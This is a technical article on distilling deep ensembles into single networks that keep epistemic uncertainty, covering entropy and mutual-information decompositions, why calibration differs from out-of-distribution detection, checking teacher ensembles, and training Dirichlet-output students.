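# Distilling Ensembles into Single Networks While Preserving Epistemic Uncertainty

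## What ensemble disagreement measures and what ordinary distillation discards

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models that perform the same task, usually by averaging them. The standard version for neural networks is the deep ensemble, described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It consists of several copies of one network, called members, which are trained separately. Each member starts from different random weights and gets the training data in a different order. The ensemble then averages the members' predicted probabilities. The paper uses five members by default.

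All the members learn from the same examples, so they usually give similar outputs on inputs that resemble those examples. They often differ on an input unlike anything in the training set, because nothing in training pushed them towards a common output there. Disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions on one input, can therefore be a sign that training did not prepare the ensemble for that input.

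An ensemble of M networks needs M times the compute, memory and storage of one, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. The networks are trained only once, but all M must run for every prediction, which is a real obstacle on a phone or in any system that has to respond quickly. The usual remedy is distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble, the teacher, so that only the student has to be deployed. In ordinary distillation, the student learns only the teacher's average prediction, which preserves most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but not the disagreement among its networks.

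### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A classifier can put 50% on each of two classes for two different reasons. The input may be ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 that also splits human labellers evenly. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data and would remain even with more data. Or the training set may have contained nothing like the input. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data. Some papers call aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty" and epistemic uncertainty "knowledge uncertainty" or "model uncertainty". Collecting more labelled examples like the unfamiliar input may therefore improve the classifier, while doing so for the ambiguous digit would waste money.

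*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as absolute. Classes that overlap on one measurement may separate once a second is available, so what looked like noise becomes something the model could have learned. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the phrase "more data" and separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only a richer kind of data would remove. For example, a million more photographs of roads by day may do little to reduce a network's uncertainty about roads at night. The second kind matters a great deal for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

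### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers, the standard way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy. If p is a vector of class probabilities, its entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693.

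Write pₘ for the output of member m on some input and p̄ for the average of all M outputs. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side, the entropy of the average prediction, represents total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member to believe.

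Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent form that makes the link to disagreement plain. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is 0 only when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the members' outputs to their mean, I = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄). It is 0 if all members give the same output.

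Three ensembles of two members each show how this behaves. All figures are in nats.

| Members' outputs | Average | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

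In the top row, both members give each class a probability of 0.5. In the middle row, each member puts nearly all its probability on a different class. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so its entropy is also the same. The two columns that depend on the individual members differ between the rows. Expected entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.056, and mutual information rises from 0 to about 0.64.

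The bottom row shows a weakness of mutual information. These members also favour opposite classes, but their mutual information is only 0.02 because each spreads its probability widely. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same problem for outputs that are "diffuse but distinct". Wimmer and colleagues argue that an epistemic measure should be at its maximum when a learner regards every probability of the positive class, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information in that case is about 0.19 nats, well below the 0.64 of the two confident members that disagree. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run, and that the error of the estimate can be large. Using only five or ten members adds sampling error.

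These objections are sound, and they limit what anyone can conclude from a high or low score. They matter less when mutual information is used as a distillation target, because it exactly measures one kind of disagreement among the members, however well that disagreement reflects ignorance. A student that reproduces the scores faithfully will also reproduce their limitations.

### What a student learns from the average

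Mean distillation is training the student to match only the teacher's average prediction. With s(x) for the student's output on input x, the loss is

L = average over x of KL( p̄(x) ‖ s(x) )

In the top two rows of the table, the target is (0.5, 0.5). Any given student output therefore has the same loss and gradient for both inputs, so training pushes the student towards the same output. Once the student reaches it, its entropy is 0.693 for both inputs. A user who sets an alarm on high entropy will get one for each input, but won't be able to tell whether the input is ambiguous or the teacher's members contradict each other. A bigger student or longer training does not help, because the targets are identical.

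It might seem that showing the student the members' outputs one at a time, without averaging first, would get round this. For a student with a single probability vector as its output it does not, because

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ s) = KL(p̄ ‖ s) + I

The disagreement appears in this loss as a term that does not depend on the student's weights, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. To preserve the disagreement, the student needs a different kind of output.

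### From model compression to distribution distillation

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the basic procedure in 2006 and called it model compression. They ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble and trained a small network on the ensemble's scores. The small networks often matched the ensembles' accuracy with a thousandth of the parameters.

The word "distillation" came from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their starting point was that a trained classifier's small probabilities hold information. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed, and that shows which 2s resemble which other digits. Numbers that small hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with the softmax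 temperature. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T flattens the probabilities. Logits of 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 5. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during distillation, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. In one test, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the inputs used for distillation. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

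"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports distilling an ensemble of ten speech-recognition networks, each with about 85 million parameters. A single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ensemble 61.1% and the student 60.8%. The student therefore kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation at inference. The aim throughout was accuracy, and the ensemble's average prediction is the right target for that aim.

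In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) sought reliable probabilities, "especially away from the training data". Their Bayesian teacher averaged predictions over many sets of weights drawn from an approximation to the posterior, the distribution over plausible weights given the data, rather than over a handful of separate training runs. They credit Snelson and Ghahramani (2005) with compressing this sort of teacher earlier, using a simpler type of student. On a toy problem with two input dimensions and 20 training points, they measured the KL divergence from a near-exact reference. It was 0.246 for an ordinary network, 0.007 for the sampled teacher and 0.009 for the best student. They trained that student on points from all over the input square, including corners far from any data, so a student can learn the teacher's average prediction far from the data if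 it is trained on inputs there. Covering the input space this way is much harder for images, which have many more dimensions.

The distillation target was still the average prediction. Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020), in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the method for losing every other statistic of the posterior. They distil the expected entropy as well, and subtract it from the entropy of the average prediction to get the mutual information.

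Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, set out the more general task of distribution distillation, in which the student learns to match the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, instead gave the student one output head for each member. Park and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, write that existing techniques still struggle to preserve uncertainty, partly because smaller networks tend to vary less.

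### Calibration is a different property

A mean-distilled student can score very well on the usual tests of uncertainty because most of them measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a dataset. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common summary of calibration. The evaluator sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. An ECE of zero is perfect, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. The value of −ln p is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. NLL is a proper scoring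 rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Korattikara and colleagues' single network had an NLL of 0.061, their teacher 0.042 and their student 0.050.

For an ensemble, ECE and NLL use only the averaged prediction and the true label. Suppose a two-member ensemble is tested on 2,000 inputs. On half of them both members output (0.5, 0.5), and on the other half they output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), so the average is always (0.5, 0.5). If the labels split evenly within each half, the ensemble and a student that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input both have an ECE of 0 and the same NLL. The ensemble's mutual information still separates the two halves perfectly, but the student's outputs can't because they are identical for every input.

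Calibration is also undefined for a single input, because one label gives no frequency to compare with the predicted probability. Malinin and colleagues call it a "per-dataset, rather than per-prediction" assessment. Rare inputs therefore barely affect it. If one test input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the model is confidently wrong on all of them, its ECE rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of how a model behaves once the data shift.

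OOD detection needs a separate measure, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size.

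Malinin and colleagues measured all of these on students distilled from an ensemble of 100 image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the mean-distilled student had lower error than a single ordinary network (28.0% against 30.4%), as well as lower NLL (1.06 against 1.16) and ECE (8.2% against 9.3%). It was slightly worse than the single network at telling CIFAR-100 images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, with an AUROC of 73.8% against 75.6%. The ensemble reached 88.4% with mutual information as the score and 82.4% with total uncertainty.

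Total uncertainty depends only on the average, so a student that copied the average perfectly on every image would also have scored 82.4%. Averaging explains 6 points of the shortfall. The other 8.6 points arose because the student failed to reproduce even the average on unfamiliar images. When Malinin and colleagues added images from CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, to the distillation inputs, the mean-distilled student's score rose to 80.6%, which fits this explanation.

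When the models were trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the ensemble's predictions did not measurably hurt detection. The ensemble detected LSUN images about equally well by total uncertainty (94.5%) and by mutual information (94.4%). Malinin and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's low aleatoric uncertainty. When familiar inputs are rarely ambiguous, high entropy is already a fair sign that an input is unfamiliar. The mean-distilled student nonetheless scored 89.0%, below the single network's 91.3%.

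## Choosing and checking the teacher ensemble

A student that copies its teacher ensemble perfectly will also fail to flag any unfamiliar input that the ensemble fails to flag. Before distillation, it therefore makes sense to check whether the members' disagreement is a useful sign of unfamiliar inputs, starting with what makes the members differ.

### Sources of disagreement

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the data order. In a bootstrap ensemble, the training data varies too, because each member trains on n examples drawn with replacement from the original n, which leaves out about 37% of them. Posterior sampling, which Korattikara and colleagues used for their teacher, also depends on a prior distribution over weights.

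Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate what these methods capture. With D for the training set and s for the seed, the variance of a prediction ŷ splits in two:

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_s(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_s[ŷ])

A network's predictions vary between seeds on the same data, and they would also vary with a different training set of the same size. A seed ensemble estimates only the first kind of variation because its members share one dataset. A bootstrap ensemble is meant to estimate both, but it can only reuse examples already collected. Exact posterior sampling is infeasible for large networks, and the common approximations often cover a single region of plausible weights.

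Nothing guarantees that variation between seeds has the right size. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows this for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent then fits the data perfectly but never changes the part of the initial weights that the training inputs leave unconstrained. The variance of the members' predictions on an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the standard deviation of the initial weights and Px is the part of x outside the span of the training inputs. Exact Bayesian inference, with a prior of standard deviation τ over the weights, gives τ²‖Px‖². Both formulas rank inputs identically, which is useful for detection. But the scale of the ensemble's variance depends on α, a training setting, so doubling α quadruples the variance with no change in the data. Drawing the initial weights from the prior would fix the scale in this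 case.

Small ensembles also tend to understate variance. The variance of M independent draws around their own mean is, on average, (M − 1)/M of the true variance, or half for two members and 80% for five. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, therefore multiply their disagreement scores by M/(M − 1) before comparing ensembles of different sizes. The same correction works approximately for mutual information when the members' predictions are close together.

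If the outputs of a teacher's M members on an input follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from them has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. The student will learn much of this sampling error as if it were signal. Only the student runs after deployment, so extra teacher members add no computation at that stage, and the teacher can reasonably be much larger than an ensemble meant for direct use.

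### The case for seed ensembles

If seed ensembles ignore variation in the data, it is not obvious why they work as well as they do. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a frequentist explanation. They first show that, for a large training set of n examples, the Bayesian mutual information on an input is approximately

I ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k, and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of pₖ across training sets. They then prove that a bootstrap ensemble gives the same value as n grows, and split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to seeds and a part due to resampling.

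To compare the two parts, they trained an ordinary ensemble on each of four datasets, then another on each of many randomly reweighted versions of the data. This took 650 networks for CIFAR-10. The middle columns below show the slopes of best-fit lines across test inputs.

| Dataset (training examples) | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ordinary ensemble and seed part |
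|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (1.28 million) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AG News, news articles (120,000) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (900) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Seeds account for the larger part in every case. Taken at face value, the slopes imply that an ordinary ensemble recovers about 88% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 (0.98/1.11) but only about half on ISIC. Bootstrapping the teacher is therefore probably worth the effort with a few hundred examples.

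The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities and that the data identify it, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful for deep networks. The experiments use ordinary test examples from each dataset, so they support seed ensembles near the training data but don't test them far from it.

### Members that agree and are wrong

Jiménez and colleagues object that variance is only part of epistemic uncertainty. The rest is bias, the error that remains after averaging over seeds and datasets, and disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal it. They show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise. The members of a deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and agreed on the wrong curve, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the misfit raised the estimate of data noise instead. Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated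 the variance measured by retraining on fresh datasets.

This doesn't contradict Jain and Bates, whose assumptions rule out bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately on held-out data. This advice seems right, and it applies equally to a student.

Errors shared by ensemble members can cause worse problems than low disagreement. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested an ensemble of three world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment from recent observations and an action, in a simulation where a disc pushes a T-shaped block. All three members used the same frozen image encoder. Disagreement was useful under familiar conditions, where its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56. They then changed the physics partway through each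 run and compared it with an otherwise identical run without the change.

| Change | Error in block position | Gap between prediction and next observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| High friction between disc and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor. The shove figures were measured just before the moved block entered the models' input. Two steps later, with the block in view, disagreement had fallen to ×0.74. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to ×1.13, more than any physical change did.

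The cause was that the models had learned to ignore the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the recent frames with copies of the current one, removing all evidence of that motion, the models' error changed by at most a few percent. Since no member used the evidence that the floor had changed, more varied seeds would not have helped. This is one task, and the members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on, but that model also ignored motion.

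Architecture can also limit disagreement between ensemble members. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the members of an ensemble of graph networks, which repeatedly average information between neighbouring nodes, converge to very similar functions. The members mostly agreed even on shifted inputs where errors grew.

### Disagreement in large models

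There is some reason to expect bigger networks to disagree less with each other. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers many networks sorted into groups, with predictions averaged within each group. As the groups grow, the averages approach the same value and the disagreement between them collapses to zero, although the individual networks differ as much as before. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over its own internal parts in a similar way.

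In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on MNIST, widening the networks lowered mutual information on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by masking different weights. Their mutual information came close to that of a fully trained ensemble, so the differences between ensemble members may survive inside a wide network, though Kirsch notes that this result doesn't prove it.

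The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width even though disagreement fell, because the smaller scores still ranked the inputs well. Small scores are a bigger problem for distillation, because the student has to learn their values, and scores that are all close to zero are a weak signal even when their order is right.

Long training can remove disagreement too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes an ensemble of eight networks trained across many simulated tasks. In each task, a hidden coin flip sets the chance of a positive label at 10% or 90%, and the networks' data carry no information about the coin. The best prediction is 50%, and all eight networks converged on it. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. This result applies most directly to models trained over many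 tasks. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear case above.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 comparisons of public language models, as the amount by which the pooled prediction improves on the average member. It shrank slowly with the number of parameters N, as N^(−γ) with γ between about 0.12 and 0.20. The error left after pooling shrank faster. In one family, by their fitted exponents, ten times as many parameters cut disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. This is partly reassuring, because disagreement reveals a growing share of the total error as models get larger, even though both shrink. But how fast that share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss a perfect model would have, and disagreement doesn't reveal errors the members have in common at any model size.

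### Pushing the members apart

If a teacher ensemble's members disagree only weakly, training them to disagree more can help when the networks are small but often hurts when they are large. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 classification ensembles with four training penalties, one of them based on the same formula as mutual information. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

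Large classifiers are confident and correct on most inputs. When every member gives the right class nearly all the probability, making them differ means making at least one of them worse. Abe and colleagues found that the added disagreement was largely on inputs that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. This also makes the ensemble a worse teacher, because the student would learn to give uncertain predictions on inputs where there is little reason for uncertainty. Large regression ensembles could still benefit from more disagreement, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

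Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had a similar result with language models. A diversity penalty increased disagreement at every size, but the members' higher losses largely cancelled the gain. Varying the data or the architectures is a better way to make the teacher more diverse. Abe and colleagues found that mixing architectures of similar quality helped slightly, though less than using stronger networks.

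### When the base model is too large to train several times

Few teams can pre-train a large language model five times, so the usual substitute is an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves the pre-trained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction ΔW = αBA, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters and α is a constant. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained five adapters on LLaMA-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes 25 GB of disk space. Each adapter takes 30 MB. B starts at zero and A at random, so all the members begin as the same function and become different during fine-tuning. On six multiple-choice datasets, the ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter.

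*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats such members as approximate samples from a posterior over fine-tuned models. That posterior is conditional on the pre-trained weights, so a mistake from pre-training can affect every member.

Ensemble members that share part of their training disagree much less than independently trained ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let copies of a partly trained model continue training separately and found that the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was about 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445, where b/T is the fraction of training the copies shared. Copies that share half their training therefore lose about 63% of the disagreement. LoRA pairs started 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half as much disagreement as full copies started at the same point. Together, these results imply that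 the LoRA pairs kept roughly 8–15% of the disagreement that independent runs would show.

Some of this can be recovered. *POETS* (2026) reports that raising the adapters' rank (the inner dimension of BA) from 16 to 256 made a LoRA ensemble more diverse, and so did giving each member its own random weighting of the training examples.

Freezing the whole network and training several separate final layers on top of it takes even less compute. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions of such an ensemble on familiar images had a variance of 0.00005, against 0.0221 for a full deep ensemble. A penalty on correlated activations raised the variance to 0.0093 without reducing accuracy. That looks better than Abe and colleagues' results, but the extra diversity improved detection only when the frozen features were good enough.

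If the budget allows, it is worth training a few independent copies of a smaller model from the same family and comparing their disagreement with that of adapters on that model. This gives a rough idea of how much disagreement is lost by using adapters instead of independent copies.

### Testing the teacher before distillation

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Whether it rises on unfamiliar ones is an empirical matter. The test needs only the trained teacher and some labelled data:

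1. Choose the shifts that deployment is likely to bring and prepare each at several levels of severity. Include one that changes how inputs relate to outcomes, like the slippery floor, and one that should be harmless, like the lighting. Where severity has no natural scale, use distance from the training data in the network's feature space.
2. Set an alarm threshold on held-out familiar data, for example the level of disagreement that 5% of those inputs exceed.
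3. At each level of severity, plot the teacher's error, its average disagreement and the share of inputs that trigger the alarm. With 200 inputs per level, a true alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.
4. Plot the entropy of the average prediction as well. If it detects the shifts as well as mutual information does, as happened with Malinin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble, mean distillation may be enough.
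5. Compare the results with a minimum standard written down beforehand.

The standard depends on how much harm a missed alarm would do. A modest standard would require that disagreement never falls as error rises, and that the alarm rate is at least 20% wherever the shift has doubled the error. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble would fail both requirements.

A team whose teacher fails the check should not go on to distill it, because the student will at best reproduce the failure. The plot often suggests what to try next. If disagreement is flat under one kind of shift, the team should first remove the input that would reveal the shift and see whether the members' predictions change. If they don't, the members aren't using that input, and either the training data need to vary in that respect or the system needs a different signal. One such signal is the gap between each prediction and the next observation.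 In Khan and Šiljak's tests, it rose under all three physical changes in the table, though it can only be measured after the robot has acted.

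## Training a student that outputs a Dirichlet distribution

Malinin and colleagues kept the architecture of an ordinary classifier, with one output per class, but interpreted the outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution so that the student could represent disagreement. One pass through this Dirichlet student, also known as a Prior Network, gives both an average prediction and a spread around it.

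### The Dirichlet distribution and its precision

For K classes, a Dirichlet distribution has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, the concentrations. Its density at a probability vector p is

Dir(p; α) = [Γ(α₀) / Πₖ Γ(αₖ)] · Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and the precision α₀ is the sum of the concentrations. The probability of class k has mean mₖ = αₖ/α₀ and variance mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1). A higher precision with the same mean therefore gives a narrower distribution. When every concentration is 1, all probability vectors are equally likely. Concentrations above 1 give a single peak, and concentrations below 1 push the density towards the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability.

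The student computes its concentrations from its logits as αₖ = exp(zₖ). The mean of the Dirichlet is then exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the ordinary softmax, so the student predicts class probabilities the same way a standard softmax classifier does. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies the precision, Σₖ αₖ, by exp(c). The student can therefore use the precision to represent disagreement among the ensemble members without changing its mean prediction.

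The uncertainty measures from the first section have closed forms for a Dirichlet, so they can be computed without sampling. The formulas use the digamma function ψ, the derivative of ln Γ, which is close to ln x for large x and satisfies ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x.

- Total uncertainty: H(m) = −Σₖ mₖ ln mₖ
- Expected entropy: ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σₖ mₖ ψ(αₖ + 1)
- Mutual information: the first minus the second

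A Dirichlet distribution over three classes with concentrations (1, 1, 1) has mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The entropy of this mean, which measures total uncertainty, is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. The expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, which leaves a mutual information of 0.265. Concentrations of (100, 100, 100) give the same mean and total uncertainty, but the expected entropy is 1.095 and the mutual information only 0.003. The flat distribution corresponds to an ensemble whose members' predictions differ widely, and the narrow one to an ensemble whose members all predict nearly equal class probabilities because the input is ambiguous.

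When the precision is large, mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2α₀). Precision is therefore close to being disagreement on an inverted scale.

### Fitting the Dirichlet to the members' outputs

Malinin and colleagues treat the M members' outputs on an input as M samples from an unknown Dirichlet, and train the student to make those samples as probable as possible. Write pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives to class k, and ℓₖ for the average of its logarithm over the members:

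ℓₖ = (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘₖ

Taking the negative logarithm of the density and averaging over the members gives the loss for one input:

L = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ℓₖ

The full loss is the average of L over the transfer inputs, which are the inputs for which the teacher provides targets. It uses no labels.

Setting the derivative with respect to αₖ to zero shows what the best possible student would do:

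ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) = ℓₖ

The left side is the expected value of ln pₖ under the Dirichlet, so the student matches the members' average log-probability for each class. Disagreement affects this target because the average of the logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average, and the gap between them widens as the members' predictions spread out. A student with an ordinary softmax output can't represent that gap, but a Dirichlet student can match it by lowering its precision.

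For two ensemble members that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the solution is roughly α = (12.1, 3.0). Its mean is (0.80, 0.20), which matches the ensemble's average to two decimals, and its mutual information is 0.031 nats, compared with 0.032 for the ensemble.

### Storage, smoothing and temperature

If the temperature were fixed, training would require only the K averages ℓₖ from the ensemble. Malinin and colleagues instead stored every member's logits, because the averages depend on the temperature, which changes during training. With 100 members and 50,000 images, that is 50 million numbers for CIFAR-10 and 500 million for CIFAR-100. They ran the ensemble only on the original images, then trained the student on randomly flipped, shifted and rotated copies paired with the resulting targets.

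For a student that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, an ensemble of 20 members gave better results than one of 5, but 50 and 100 members brought no clear further gain. The variance estimated from 20 members still has a relative standard error of about 32% on any one input, so the student probably averages out some of that error across similar inputs.

The logarithm in ℓₖ causes a numerical problem. A confident member can give a class a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and ln 0 is undefined. Malinin and colleagues therefore mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every member's output:

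pₘₖ → (1 − γ) pₘₖ + γ/K, with γ = 10⁻⁴

With ten classes, no probability can then fall below 10⁻⁵, and no logarithm below about −11.5.

Getting training to start is a harder problem. On most training images the members are nearly certain, so their outputs lie close to a corner. An untrained student's Dirichlet is centred on the middle and gives the corners almost no probability. For ten classes, the chance that a flat Dirichlet produces a vector with any class above 0.99 is 10⁻¹⁷. Malinin and colleagues argue that gradient descent struggles when the student's distribution overlaps so little with the ensemble's.

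The remedy is to raise the softmax temperature T, which flattens the members' outputs. If a member gives one of ten classes 99.9% at T = 1 and splits the rest evenly, it gives that class only 22% at T = 10. The student's concentrations become exp(zₖ/T), so its Dirichlet and the distribution of the members' outputs both move towards the middle of the simplex and overlap. High temperature also shrinks the differences between members, so training has to end at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, the temperature stayed at 10 for the first 30 passes through the data, fell linearly to 1 over the next 30, and remained there for the last 30.

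Malinin and colleagues tried starting temperatures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Training succeeded only at 5 or higher, and starting above 10 gave no significant improvement. They did not test other schedules extensively. The mean-distilled student did worse with annealing, so they trained it at a constant temperature of 2.5. The training difficulty is therefore specific to fitting a distribution over probability vectors.

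### Why the loss breaks down with many classes

Annealing was enough for datasets with up to 200 classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) then applied the likelihood loss to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and to a translation model that chooses each word fragment from 40,000. Training did not begin to converge in either case.

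They traced the failure to the gradient. For the Dirichlet student it is

∂L/∂zₖ = αₖ [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − ℓₖ]

while for mean distillation it is just sₖ − p̄ₖ, the student's probability minus the ensemble's average. A class with an average probability of 10⁻⁶ hardly matters in mean distillation, and it would matter no less at 10⁻⁹. In the Dirichlet gradient, the same change shifts ℓₖ by 6.9. A classifier with 1,000 outputs has hundreds of such tail classes on every input, and their gradients add up.

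Ryabinin and colleagues worked through a simple case in which the target gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 evenly among the others, and the student starts from a flat Dirichlet. The correct class's share of the summed gradient sizes across all logits is as follows.

| Loss | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distillation | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood of the members' outputs | 3.5% | 0.09% |
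| Forward KL to a target Dirichlet | 3.3% | 0.007% |
| Reverse KL to a target Dirichlet | 62% | 62% |

The lower two rows use a target Dirichlet with the same mean and a precision of 100,000. Forward KL is KL(target ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ target).

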